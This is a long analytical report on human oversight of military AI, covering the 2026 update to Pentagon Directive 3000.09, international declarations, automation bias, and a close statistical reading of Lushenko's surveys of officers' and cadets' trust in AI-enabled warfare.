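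### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. One of its aims, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing or left commanders and operators less room for judgement.

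NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave early September as the deadline for updating the weapons directive. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. A new version could change who reviews a weapon, how much testing it needs, or whether targeting software counts as a weapon.

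According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, Congress passed a law requiring the defence secretary to notify its defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June 2026 to keep lethal force under human authority.

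### Other governments and the United Nations

The US government also launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. It is not legally binding, but it covers military AI in general, including software that supports decisions. It therefore applies more clearly than Directive 3000.09 to an officer reading a machine's recommendation. Its signatories agree that states should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and to guard against automation bias.

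British policy is similarly broad. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, quotes the phrase "appropriate human oversight" from JSP 936, the British rules on military AI issued in November 2024. It also quotes an earlier British policy paper's promise of "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". This wording allows people to be involved in different ways at different stages and does not require a person to approve every action.

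At the United Nations, a group of government experts has spent years discussing autonomous weapons, but states still have no agreed definition of them (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The group's 2025 working draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the rival terms "judgement" and "control". It also included a clause on reducing automation bias among the weapons' operators. The draft concerns weapons that can attack without further human action, so it would not directly regulate a program that gives a general three plans to choose from. But the clause addresses the risk that a person who is present and formally able to intervene may still accept the machine's error.

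In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is the narrowest of these texts. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, welcomes it in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* but considers the launch decision the easy part. He worries more about AI in ordinary sensors, intelligence reports and planning tools, whose output may reach a president who does not know that AI has shaped it.

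Earlier wording would have gone further. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" would cover an AI system that reports an incoming attack. According to Shanahan, a draft of the Political Declaration contained nearly the same wording, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

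### Appropriate judgement and meaningful control

Campaigners and many governments prefer the term "meaningful human control" to the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither term has an agreed definition, but they differ in emphasis. A person exercises judgment when making a decision, which may come long before an attack, whereas control concerns what the person can do about the attack itself, such as foreseeing what the weapon will hit, limiting where it goes and calling it off. "Meaningful" also suggests a minimum that every weapon must meet, while an "appropriate" level depends on the circumstances and might sometimes be very low.

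Suppose a commander launches a drone that will search 100 square kilometres for six hours and attack any enemy radar it finds. On the American view, the commander may have exercised enough judgement by studying the drone's test results and confirming that no civilian radars were in the area. Supporters of meaningful control would also want to know whether, in the fifth hour, the commander could tell what the drone was about to attack and could stop it. They would be more comfortable with a half-hour search of ten square kilometres.

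The two positions overlap in practice because Directive 3000.09 requires a form of control. Weapons must complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must stop or seek further instructions.

Amoroso and colleagues propose extending meaningful control to decision-support software because such software can satisfy both standards on paper. They hold that the officer must be able to act as a safeguard against the software's failures.

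### Five purposes of oversight

How much human control is enough depends on what the oversight is for, and people who want a human involved may want it for different reasons.

The most familiar purpose of human oversight is to catch errors. The overseer needs enough time to check, the competence to recognise a mistake, and information from outside the system being checked. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each watched 12 short videos of a person approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. Some videos carried labels imitating those of object-recognition AI, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the wrong labels had a detectable effect on the decisions, which the paper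 attributes to the trainees' confidence in what they could see for themselves. An officer at headquarters who sees only the software's output cannot check it this way.

The clearest sign that an overseer is failing to catch errors is that they approve deliberately planted bad recommendations as often as good ones. Very short review times are another warning sign. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported on a September 2026 hearing in Washington where speed was the main concern, after errors in that year's war with Iran.

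An attack can be illegal even when software has identified the target correctly, so applying the law is a separate task. If an enemy commander is at home in a crowded block of flats, the law of war requires the attacker to weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage. The overseer needs to know who else is in the building, how important the commander is and what other means are available, and must understand the law or be able to consult a lawyer. The lawyers who reviewed the missile before the army bought it cannot have known any of this. If an approved target file gives 97% confidence in the commander's identity but no estimate of civilian harm, someone has checked the identification but skipped the legal judgement.

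Oversight can also keep a person responsible for a decision. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated the same enemy position, and Ramos authorised fire. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. Human judgement failed to catch the error, but everyone knew who had made the decision. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped, but still opposes letting machines decide to kill in close combat.

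To be responsible in more than name, a person must understand the situation and have some influence on the outcome. When nobody does, the operator can blame the software during an inquiry, the developer can blame the operator, and the commander can blame the approved procedure. The inquiry may also punish a junior operator who had no real means of preventing the harm.

Political control applies above the level of individual targets, because armed force should serve the aims a government has chosen. A sergeant's careful check of each target does little to ensure this if the campaign has drifted from what ministers authorised. Ministers and legislators need to know which systems the armed forces use and what those systems do, and to have the authority to stop them. The civilian under secretaries in the Pentagon's review and the law on reporting waivers both support this control. Political control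 is missing if ministers learn from the newspapers that a system is in use, or if individually approved strikes escalate a war that ministers meant to contain.

The last purpose, legitimacy, is the most disputed. Many people believe that a human should decide whether another person dies, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. The person deciding must be entitled to do so and must actually consider the case. An official whose only reason for a strike is that the software recommended it has not met that standard. Someone who cares only about the number of lives saved will reject this argument, because if human approval adds errors, it also adds deaths. But armed forces depend on the consent of citizens, allies and their own members, and surveyed US officers have preferred regulated AI.

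### An experiment that narrowed the choices

These purposes can conflict. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an accurate AI system removes a person's options. The final sample of 274 people, recruited online, supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and then had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all.

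The simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. One group could choose from all six actions, and the others from four, two or one. The researchers made the AI perfectly accurate, so it never removed the correct action. In the tenth video every action led to a crash, so every participant experienced at least one. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

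The group with one action, which had no real choice, made better and faster decisions than each of the other groups. Its members also felt less responsible for the crash. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy or felt responsibility between the groups with two, four and six actions.

Two options were no safer than six, which is odd because even a guesser should normally do better with fewer wrong answers available. The paper is also inconsistent about how responsible participants held the AI. Its summary reports no change between groups, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six options. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly.

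People can feel responsible for an outcome without being responsible for it. Participants gave their ratings just after a crash that no available choice could have prevented, yet those with several options felt more responsible for it. That group had probably crashed more drones earlier through their own mistakes, which may have affected their answers. Either way, a designer could make officers feel responsible by placing a few useless alternatives beside the recommended plan. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that they should not count as oversight.

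The result does not transfer directly to air strikes. The participants were civilians, the AI was never wrong in the first nine videos, and rejecting every action could not save the drone. Participants rarely rejected every action, at most 22 times in about 700 decisions in any group. An officer who rejects a proposed strike usually prevents it, so even a single recommendation can leave a real choice between attacking and not attacking. The experiment is closer to missile defence, where doing nothing may mean losing the ship.

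It also shows that the right design depends on the purpose. If the only aim is to avoid crashes and the AI is nearly perfect, removing the choice makes sense, and the person may be unnecessary. If the aim is to keep someone responsible, the person needs at least one workable alternative and enough understanding to choose it. If the AI is sometimes wrong, that alternative may also prevent accidents.

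### Approval without control

Officers can lose control while keeping their formal powers, and Amoroso and colleagues attribute much of this loss to two kinds of time pressure. One is inherent in the situation. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster detection will give leaders more time to think. But even a system with excellent test results may occasionally report an attack that is not happening, and believing it could be catastrophic, so leaders would have to verify each warning. If the software saved four minutes and verification took six, leaders would have two minutes less than before.

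The other kind of pressure comes from the organisation. Amoroso and colleagues rely on anonymously sourced reports by the magazines +972 and Local Call about Israeli targeting in Gaza. Sources in the targeting division said software helped them go from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One source said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Another said staff often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it. If these accounts are accurate, reviewers could still reject a target, but their superiors gave them little time to check it and an incentive not to look for problems.

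Ordinary habits of thought add to the problem. People tend to judge by the information in front of them and neglect what is missing. A recommendation also acts as an anchor, keeping later estimates close to it. An officer who sees a name on a list of targets begins with the idea that the person is a target, and has to make an effort to think of evidence the list leaves out.

Officers also have a personal reason to defer to the software. If they override it and are wrong, they will take the blame alone, whereas if they accept bad advice, they can blame the software at least in part. Dobos and colleagues describe a related effect, moral buffering, in which people defer to a machine partly to protect themselves from guilt. They also discuss the fear that officers who seldom make hard moral decisions will lose the ability to make them. We shouldn't assume that any of this is inevitable, since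 the Australian trainees in their experiment gave the labels no detectable weight, although those trainees had no superior demanding 100 decisions a day.

The argument is strongest where the pressure on reviewers is measurable. If an army doubles the number of recommendations without adding reviewers, each reviewer has on average half as long for each one, whatever the policy on human judgement. Its records will still show a human approval for every strike.

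### Judgement exercised in advance

Defenders of the American approach can reply that the moment before a strike is often the worst time to make a judgement, because an officer under fire is tired, frightened and short of information. The people who design a system, test it and write the rules for its use have months, and can consult lawyers, engineers and experienced commanders. Directive 3000.09 relies heavily on this earlier design, testing and rule-writing. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro, 2026) similarly considers limits built into a system and oversight throughout its life as ways to keep humans in control.

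A commander could set rules in advance, for example by forbidding software from proposing any target within 500 metres of a hospital, requiring two independent sources for every identification, and having a separate team re-examine one recommendation in 20. Those rules would shape thousands of later decisions, including those that an officer has only seconds to make. A ship under missile attack may have no realistic alternative to relying on such rules. Setting rules in advance can also serve political control better than a last-minute check, because ministers can debate a rule but cannot review every strike.

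Advance judgement works less well when the decision depends on the facts of the particular case. A rule written in March cannot establish who is inside a building in June. A hospital may have moved into a school while the database still lists its old address. Someone close to the decision therefore has to check the things most likely to have changed, and needs the time and authority to halt the strike. Advance judgement also keeps people responsible only if the organisation records who set the limits and holds them to account for the results.

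Advance testing also offers little for campaign plans and strategy, because testers can rarely measure how accurate these are. The reply also assumes that somebody has done the earlier work. Directive 3000.09 names the officials who must confirm that this work was done for an autonomous missile, but it normally names nobody for a program that recommends a target list, a campaign or a war aim. The officer who receives the program's advice may therefore be the first person in a position to question it.

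## The war college survey of trust in four kinds of AI warfare

An officer who is the first person able to question a machine's strategic advice must also be inclined to do so. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko ran a survey experiment to find out how much senior American officers trust military AI, and whether their trust depends on what the AI decides and who oversees it.

### The officers

Lushenko surveyed officers at two war colleges, the Army's in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, and the Navy's in Newport, Rhode Island. Their students include future American generals and admirals. The sample leaned towards field-grade officers, which in the Army means majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels. They knew targeting well, and many had deployed to combat and made decisions about drones. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a companion survey at the same colleges in the same month, in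 which most participants were between 36 and 55. Politicians and top commanders may order such officers to adopt AI, but the officers are senior enough to have some say in how the services develop it and train with it.

Lushenko considers the group a hard test because experienced officers may be more inclined to distrust AI than junior officers who grew up with computers. Evidence that these officers trusted AI would therefore have been more convincing, but he found mostly distrust. That result is less surprising given the sample, and lieutenants may not feel the same.

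### The four types

The scheme behind the survey combines the level of decision with the kind of oversight.

| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical decisions | Centaur warfare | Minotaur warfare |
| Strategic decisions | Mosaic warfare | Singleton warfare |

The analyst Paul Scharre coined the term "centaur warfighting" for warfare in which humans direct machines, after the mythical creature with a man's head and torso on a horse's body. Lushenko's example of human oversight is the MQ-9 Reaper drone, which can fly on autopilot and adjust to the weather while its crew makes the targeting decisions. In minotaur warfare, named after the creature with a bull's head on a man's body, the machine directs the people, who might be a foot patrol or the crews of a group of warships.

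Lushenko uses "singleton" to mean an "AI general" that shapes one country's strategy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term more broadly, for a single authority, not necessarily an AI, that makes the highest-level decisions for all of civilisation. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, applied Bostrom's idea to war and asked whether such an entity might end war or start a catastrophic one.

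Lushenko uses "machine oversight" to mean both weapons that choose targets with little or no human supervision and machines that give orders to soldiers. An officer could easily accept a drone that attacks tanks by itself but refuse to take orders from software, or the reverse.

### Why future teams may be minotaurs

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, argue that armed forces will drift towards minotaur warfare whether or not they intend to, because AI has progressed faster than robotics. Software can merge pictures from drones, satellites and helmet cameras and rank the targets in them, often better than a person could. Robots still struggle with mud, stairs and rubble, and they cannot easily haul ammunition, dig in a gun or clear a building. An army that assigns each task to whoever does it best will therefore give the thinking to machines and the physical work to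 soldiers.

The same division already exists in civilian work. In Amazon's warehouses, software chooses storage locations that make goods quickest to collect, and workers could not find the goods without directions from handheld devices. Long-haul truck drivers increasingly follow routes set by logistics software that also monitors their speed. Sparrow and Henschke think many people have missed this pattern in war because the best-known military robots fly, so they meet few obstacles and don't have to pick anything up.

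Sparrow and Henschke argue that advice from software can come to have the force of an order. Suppose an infantry squad wears headsets on which software marks threats, using sensors that no soldier can see, and the software is usually right. A soldier who ignores it puts the rest of the squad at risk, so after a while everyone follows it. Faster fighting adds to the pressure because it leaves less time to argue. They conclude that armies will have a strong reason to form minotaur teams, because these will beat centaur teams.

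Sparrow and Henschke apply this to a gun system that Scharre had presented as a model centaur. The US counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system uses radar and a computer to aim a rapid-firing gun at incoming shells. It could fire without supervision, but a human must authorise each engagement to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. Sparrow and Henschke say the team is really a minotaur if that person is unlikely ever to contradict the machine. This is a problem for a survey that describes a system as having human oversight, because officers must guess how much the human will actually do.

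Sparrow and Henschke admit that their contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is exaggerated, since an AI squad leader under a human captain looks like a minotaur to the squad and a centaur to the captain. They think an AI general is possible in the long run, because AI does well at war games, but not yet feasible, because today's simulations represent real weapons and terrain poorly. They also take seriously the objection that a machine cannot respect the people it sends to die, though they note that human commanders also use soldiers for larger purposes.

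Their prediction also depends on robots staying clumsy. If robots learn to load guns and clear buildings, an army could replace the team's human soldiers with them, creating an autonomous force in which machines do both the commanding and the fighting.

### What the officers rated

Lushenko randomly assigned each officer to one of five groups. Four groups each read about an AI-enhanced military technology used in one of the four ways. The fifth, baseline group read a scenario that did not vary the level of decision or the kind of oversight. All the officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one (low) to five (high). Lushenko defines trust as a belief that the technology will reliably perform as expected in pursuit of shared goals.

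Lushenko reports the results as changes from a baseline, so they depend heavily on what that baseline was. His account doesn't give its exact wording and describes only what it left out. The companion survey opened by asking officers to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong enemy. If the baseline was equally bare, officers would have filled in the rest themselves, and many would probably have pictured a drone with a crew, since that is what they had used. The baseline therefore did not represent a world without AI or one without human oversight.

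| Change from the baseline group | Trust | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton warfare | −18.8 percent | −18.3 percent |
| Mosaic warfare | −10.5 percent | Not stated |
| Minotaur warfare | Not stated | About +6.5 percent |

Lushenko plots all four types on charts and discusses these figures in the text. He does not say what the percentages are percentages of. They are probably not shares of officers, because he reports the change in the probability of trusting separately. The simplest interpretation is that they measure change relative to the baseline group's average rating. But the companion survey converts ratings to a scale from zero to one, and on such a scale 18.8 percent could mean 0.188 of the full range, or about three-quarters of a point on the original scale.

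If the baseline average were 3.0, the two readings would give these average trust ratings:

| Reading | Baseline | Mosaic | Singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent of the baseline average | 3.00 | 2.69 | 2.44 |
| Percentage points of the full scale | 3.00 | 2.58 | 2.25 |

The order is the same either way, and the gap between mosaic and singleton warfare is a quarter to a third of a point. Neither reading supports the claim that a fifth of the officers lost their trust.

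### Which differences were statistically significant

Average trust was significantly below the baseline for both singleton and mosaic warfare, more clearly for singleton warfare. Lushenko also estimated how much each type changed the probability that an officer would trust the technology, and only the effect of singleton warfare was significant. The fall in support for singleton warfare was about as significant as the fall in trust. For minotaur warfare, he reports a significant difference between support and trust, but reports no test of whether the 6.5 percent rise in support over the baseline could be due to chance.

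Comparing mosaic with singleton warfare isolates the effect of human oversight, since both concern strategy and only the overseer differs. The difference in trust is 8.3 (18.8 minus 10.5), but Lushenko reports no direct test of it. The 10.5 percent effect of mosaic warfare passed one test and failed the other. If the groups were of similar size and their answers equally varied, the smaller difference of 8.3 would be about as uncertain, so it might well pass neither test. The companion survey provides firmer evidence that full autonomy lowers officers' trust.

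Lushenko doesn't say how many officers took part. *Trust but verify*, an earlier Modern War Institute article by Lushenko, reports nearly one hundred usable responses to the companion survey, but that figure can't be assumed to hold for this one. A hundred officers in five groups would mean 20 in each. If ratings typically varied by about one point from officer to officer, two groups of 20 would have to differ by roughly 0.6 of a point to reach the usual 5 percent level of significance. The drop for mosaic warfare is only 0.3 or 0.4 of a point in the examples above, so either more officers took part, or their answers were unusually alike, or the test was more lenient. With the same one-point variation, a drop that small would need roughly 45 to 80 officers per group to reach significance.

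### Less distrust is not trust

Officers who read about strategic AI under human oversight (mosaic warfare) trusted it less than officers who had read nothing about its level or oversight. The drop was smaller with human oversight than without it. Lushenko writes that officers "demonstrate more trust for mosaic warfare", which a quick reader could take to mean that human oversight makes officers trust AI-made strategy. Lushenko's summary is more careful and refers to "less distrust".

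Even "distrust" is partly an interpretation. On a scale from low to high, a two may mean that an officer expects the technology to fail, or only that the officer has seen no reason yet to expect it to work. The companion survey labelled the ends of its scale "strongly distrust" and "strongly trust", and average trust there was often around 0.65 on the zero-to-one version, somewhat above the midpoint. Officers at the same colleges in the same month therefore seemed generally distrustful in one survey and leaned slightly towards trust in the other. Because the surveys used different descriptions and scales, any claim about how much officers trust AI overall should be cautious.

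The pattern across the four types suggests that much of the officers' unease was about strategy. Both of the significant falls in trust that Lushenko reports are for strategic uses. Officers supported minotaur warfare, which is tactical, more than any other type, including centaur warfare, in which a human stays in charge. That is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that officers "consistently prefer human control". They may care more about human control when software helps to decide a war's aims than when it picks targets faster than the enemy can. Lushenko cites Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who expects "warbots" to be excellent fighters but limited strategists.

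Sparrow, who expects minotaurs on the battlefield, sets nearly the same limit on AI. In a podcast by Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, he says that an order such as "Win this war" is not the right level of decision to hand over to AI.

### Supporting what they do not trust

The officers supported minotaur warfare significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this a misalignment and thinks it matters because new US Army and Navy concepts are built around that kind of warfare.

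Other researchers had already named the pattern a "trust paradox". Earlier in 2023, Sarah Kreps, Lushenko and two colleagues had published a survey experiment on it among the American public. According to Lushenko's summary, people supported AI more when it was accurate and when machines had less control, while regulation made no difference. The officers look unusual by comparison, since they gave their highest support to a type in which machines had more control.

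Lushenko's first explanation is military advantage. Officers expect AI to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it, and senior leaders have told them that this speed will decide a war against a major power. An officer can believe that and still expect the system to make mistakes.

He also suspects that officers feel social pressure to embrace a form of warfare that goes against their own preferences. In the podcast he says more strongly that the services have "enculturated" senior officers to support capabilities they do not trust, because military leaders describe AI as game-changing. His later article adds that people in a hierarchy tend to adopt the attitudes their leaders reward. If he is right, the support ratings partly measure what officers think they ought to say. The survey cannot separate this from sincere belief, but an experiment could, for example by telling half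 the officers that a respected general opposed the system.

Fear of falling behind is a third possible explanation for the gap between trust and support, but the evidence is mixed. Officers who believed that other countries' adoption of AI forced the United States to adopt it too tended to trust AI more. But a belief that raises both trust and support does not by itself explain why they differ. Lushenko also did not assign that belief at random, so it may not have caused the higher trust. The same caution applies to his findings that officers trusted AI more if they thought America had a moral obligation to use it abroad, and less if they had more education.

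The gap between trust and support may also be less of a paradox than the name suggests. An officer whose ship has no defence against drone swarms might think a new one will work six times in ten. That officer could consistently rate it two for trust and four for support. Another might support a system in order to get it into trials. It would be worrying if an officer supported fielding the system and then did not ask for trials, but two ratings on a five-point scale are not enough to identify such an officer.

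Lushenko invited all US Army chaplains to take a survey about drone strikes and found that they could regard a use of drones as legitimate and yet support it less, which he calls a legitimacy paradox. Support seems to be a separate judgement about whether to go ahead, and people can reach it for different reasons.

### The cadets

In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Lushenko and Sparrow studied students training to become officers. They examined the common assumption that younger soldiers will trust AI readily because they grew up with digital technology.

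In the podcast, Lushenko says one result shows that cadets "can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare" about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions. This implies that the cadets initially trusted strategic AI more than minotaur warfare, whereas the war college officers gave minotaur warfare their highest support. He concludes that cadets may be "digital immigrants" as much as digital natives. In his 2026 article, he also cites the study as evidence that military people do not want to hand decisions over to machines completely.

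In November 2023, Lushenko extended the companion survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, a university programme. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentified targets more often, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. They may have weighed errors against success differently, without having had to live with the errors, so their answers do not necessarily show naivety about technology.

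Colonels are older than cadets, have more education and have often been to war. Any of these could explain why the two groups differ in their trust in AI, and a cadet who trusts AI today may not trust it at 45. Since Lushenko found that education lowers trust among the senior officers, schooling or experience may have caused a difference that is attributed to age.

Sparrow warns against deferring to young people on this subject. People who grow up with a technology may learn that old fears about it were silly, or they may fail to notice that the fears were right because they are used to it. Henschke adds that neither generation's attitude determines whether a system deserves trust.

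### How far the results reach

Lushenko used a convenience sample, meaning officers he could reach, and he says that it does not represent the US military or either service. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between groups within the sample, but it does not show that officers elsewhere would respond the same way. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* offers a rare comparison, reporting surveys of students on Finland's general staff course in 2023 and 2025. The students strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks if a human stayed on the loop. Those questions were about acceptability, which is closer to Lushenko's measure of support than to his measure of trust.

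Each American officer reacted to one short scenario and could not see what the human overseer did. If an AI general of 2023 would have given bad advice, the officers were right to have little trust in singleton warfare. It would be more troubling if officers gave a system a low rating in a questionnaire but followed it under pressure, as Sparrow and Henschke expect soldiers to do.

The officers also answered less than a year after ChatGPT's release, when probably few of them had used AI for staff work. The Pentagon has since made such tools available across the force, so a class at Carlisle today would answer partly from experience. It is unclear whether that experience has made officers more or less trusting. Better systems may have raised some officers' trust, but Lushenko cites research in which people start with high trust in AI and lose it as they see mistakes.

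In 2023 he recommended more testing and experimentation to bring the use of AI into line with what service members expect. By August 2026, US Army War College Press had published *Fighting with Data*, a monograph on trust and the design of AI systems, whose foreword instead calls for systems that expose uncertainty and encourage officers to question them. Such a system might well score lower on a five-point trust scale than one that hid its uncertainty.

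## The conjoint experiment on which features of an AI system change officers' trust

The survey of four kinds of AI warfare varied only the level of decision and the kind of oversight. Officers may also care whether a system fires weapons or only watches, how often it makes mistakes, and how many people die when the army uses it. The companion survey, which Lushenko published in January 2026, varied nine such features.

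### Nine features chosen at random

Each officer read descriptions of nine new technologies that the US Army adopts in the imagined war, one at a time, and rated their trust in each from 1 to 5. A computer wrote each description by picking one option at random for every feature.

| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Platform | Ground, air or space |
| Purpose | Strikes, intelligence collection, protection or relaying communications |
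| Precision | Moderate, substantial or maximum |
| Control | Manual, mixed or fully autonomous |
| Civilian casualties | From 0–2 upwards, including 20–22 and 200–220 |
| Soldiers saved | From 0–2 upwards, including 20–22 and 200–220 |
| Contribution to the mission | Low, medium or high |
| Regulation | None, American or international |
| Another country using it | China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia |

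These options allow at least 52,488 different technologies, far too many to test one by one, so a conjoint experiment compares averages. To find the effect of autonomy, the researcher compares the average rating of all fully autonomous technologies, whatever their other features, with the average for all technologies under mixed control. Because the computer chose each technology's features at random, both sets contain about the same share of strike systems, ground systems and so on. The effects of those other features roughly cancel out, and the remaining difference between the averages comes from autonomy.

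An option's *marginal mean* is its average rating. Its *average marginal component effect* is the difference between that average and the average rating of a baseline option. The baseline was mixed control for the control feature and strikes for the purpose feature.

The officers gave more than 800 ratings, according to Lushenko's Modern War Institute article. Each officer gave nine, and fewer than a hundred responses were usable, so the ratings came from between 89 and 99 officers. The group is small, but every rating counts towards the estimates for all nine features, so a feature with three options has nearly 300 ratings per option. An ordinary experiment that split the same officers into three groups would have about 30 ratings per group. Nine ratings from one officer provide less information than one rating from each of nine officers, because some people are more trusting than others.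 Lushenko allowed for this in his margins of error.

He also checked whether the officers were paying attention by having them rate one description twice, before and after the nine main tasks. Their answers agreed 87 percent of the time. As a second check, he looked at how long they took, with limits of one and ten minutes. The lower limit is generous, because an officer who finished in a minute would have spent less than seven seconds on each description. The results held when he accounted for attentiveness.

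### The size of the effects

Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting one and dividing by four. A rating of 3, the midpoint, becomes 0.5. Multiplying an effect by four converts it back to points on the original scale.

| Change in the description | Effect on trust (0 to 1) | Points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest to most civilian casualties | −0.31 | −1.24 |
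| Moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| Mixed control to full autonomy | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| No regulation to international regulation | +0.09 | +0.36 |
| Strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 | +0.28 |
| Medium to high contribution to the mission | +0.05 | +0.20 |

These effects are changes in an average rating, although Lushenko often describes them as changes in the probability that officers trust a technology. Full autonomy lowered the average by about a third of a point. This could mean that a third of the officers lowered their ratings by one point and the rest didn't change theirs, or that many officers changed their ratings slightly, some up and some down.

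Even fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59 (3.36 out of 5). Of the averages Lushenko discusses, only the one for the highest civilian toll fell below the midpoint, at 0.47 (2.88 out of 5).

The size of an effect depends on how far apart the researcher sets the options, so the table doesn't show that officers care three times as much about civilians as about autonomy. Civilian casualties ranged from almost none to hundreds or more (one officer's comment mentions 1,000 to 2,000), while even the least precise system was moderately precise. If some systems had misidentified most of their targets, precision might have had as large an effect as casualties.

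The smaller effects are also less certain. The nine features produce at least 22 comparisons with a baseline, and Lushenko counts a result as significant if there is less than a 10 percent probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large. About two of 22 comparisons would meet that threshold even if no feature mattered. The effects of civilian casualties, precision and autonomy meet a stricter threshold of 0.1 percent, but the effect of using a system for protection instead of strikes (+0.05) meets only the 10 percent threshold.

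### Mixed control, full autonomy and manual operation

Officers' trust averaged 0.68 for systems under mixed control and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. One officer wrote, "I distrust autonomous systems that lack human oversight." But trust in manually operated systems fell between the two, so trust didn't simply rise with the amount of human control.

Lushenko sees a tension in how much oversight officers want. Operating a system by hand may give up much of the speed that makes AI attractive, and officers may also worry about the operator's mistakes. Either way, adding manual steps to reassure officers may lower their trust instead. The survey is less useful for designing the human's role, because "mixed" control could mean that a person approves each action or only that a person can step in.

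The system's purpose also matters. Lushenko reports an effect of −0.12 for systems that carry out strikes with full autonomy, and he writes in his Modern War Institute article that trust falls "sharply" in this case. The size of the drop depends on what he compared these systems with. If he compared them with strike systems under mixed control, full autonomy lowers trust by 0.12 for strikes and, given the overall average of 0.09, by about 0.08 for the other three purposes. The extra drop for strikes is then only a sixth of a point on the original scale. If −0.12 is itself the extra drop, full autonomy lowers trust by about 0.18 for strikes and 0.06 for the other purposes.

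The smaller extra penalty seems more likely. Lushenko also reports that trust was 0.10 or 0.11 higher for intelligence, communications and protection systems under mixed control, probably compared with a strike system under mixed control. The survey is therefore good evidence that officers distrust autonomous strikes, but weaker evidence that they mind autonomy much less in other uses. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found a similar worry among civilians, whose unease centred on fully autonomous lethal force.

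### What precision can make up for

Average trust was 0.59 for moderate precision, 0.62 for substantial precision and 0.70 for maximum precision. Officers trusted more reliable systems more, as calibrated trust requires, but the survey can't show whether their trust rose by the right amount.

If the effects add up, raising precision from moderate to maximum (+0.11) slightly more than offsets the loss of trust from moving from mixed control to full autonomy (−0.09). On average, officers would then trust a very precise autonomous system about as much as a moderately precise one with a human involved. Some of their comments suggest such a trade-off. One officer would want precision above 95 percent for a strike system with no human to hold accountable.

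Another officer said, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Taken literally, this is the attitude behind algorithm aversion, because no improvement in the system could fully win the officer's trust. But the same officer accepted that AI would be a big part of the future, so the remark may only mean that people should always do some checking.

### Civilian casualties and the meaning of trust

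The effect of −0.31 implies that systems causing 0–2 civilian casualties averaged about 0.78, which is higher than any average Lushenko reports directly. He found that officers rated systems lower once civilian deaths exceeded 20–22, regardless of how much the systems contributed to the mission. The number of soldiers saved also mattered, but less, and systems that saved the fewest still averaged 0.58.

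Several officers explained that they had compared the number of civilian casualties with the number of soldiers saved. One distrusted any system that could cause 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. This comparison is a poor guide to the law of war, which sets no ratio between civilian casualties and soldiers saved.

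Lushenko concludes that officers accept a greater risk to soldiers than to civilians. He presents this as evidence against theorists who argue that remote weapons erode moral restraint. The ratings show that civilian deaths matter to officers answering a questionnaire, but they are weak evidence about restraint in war, because nobody had to give up a mission or lose a soldier to protect a civilian.

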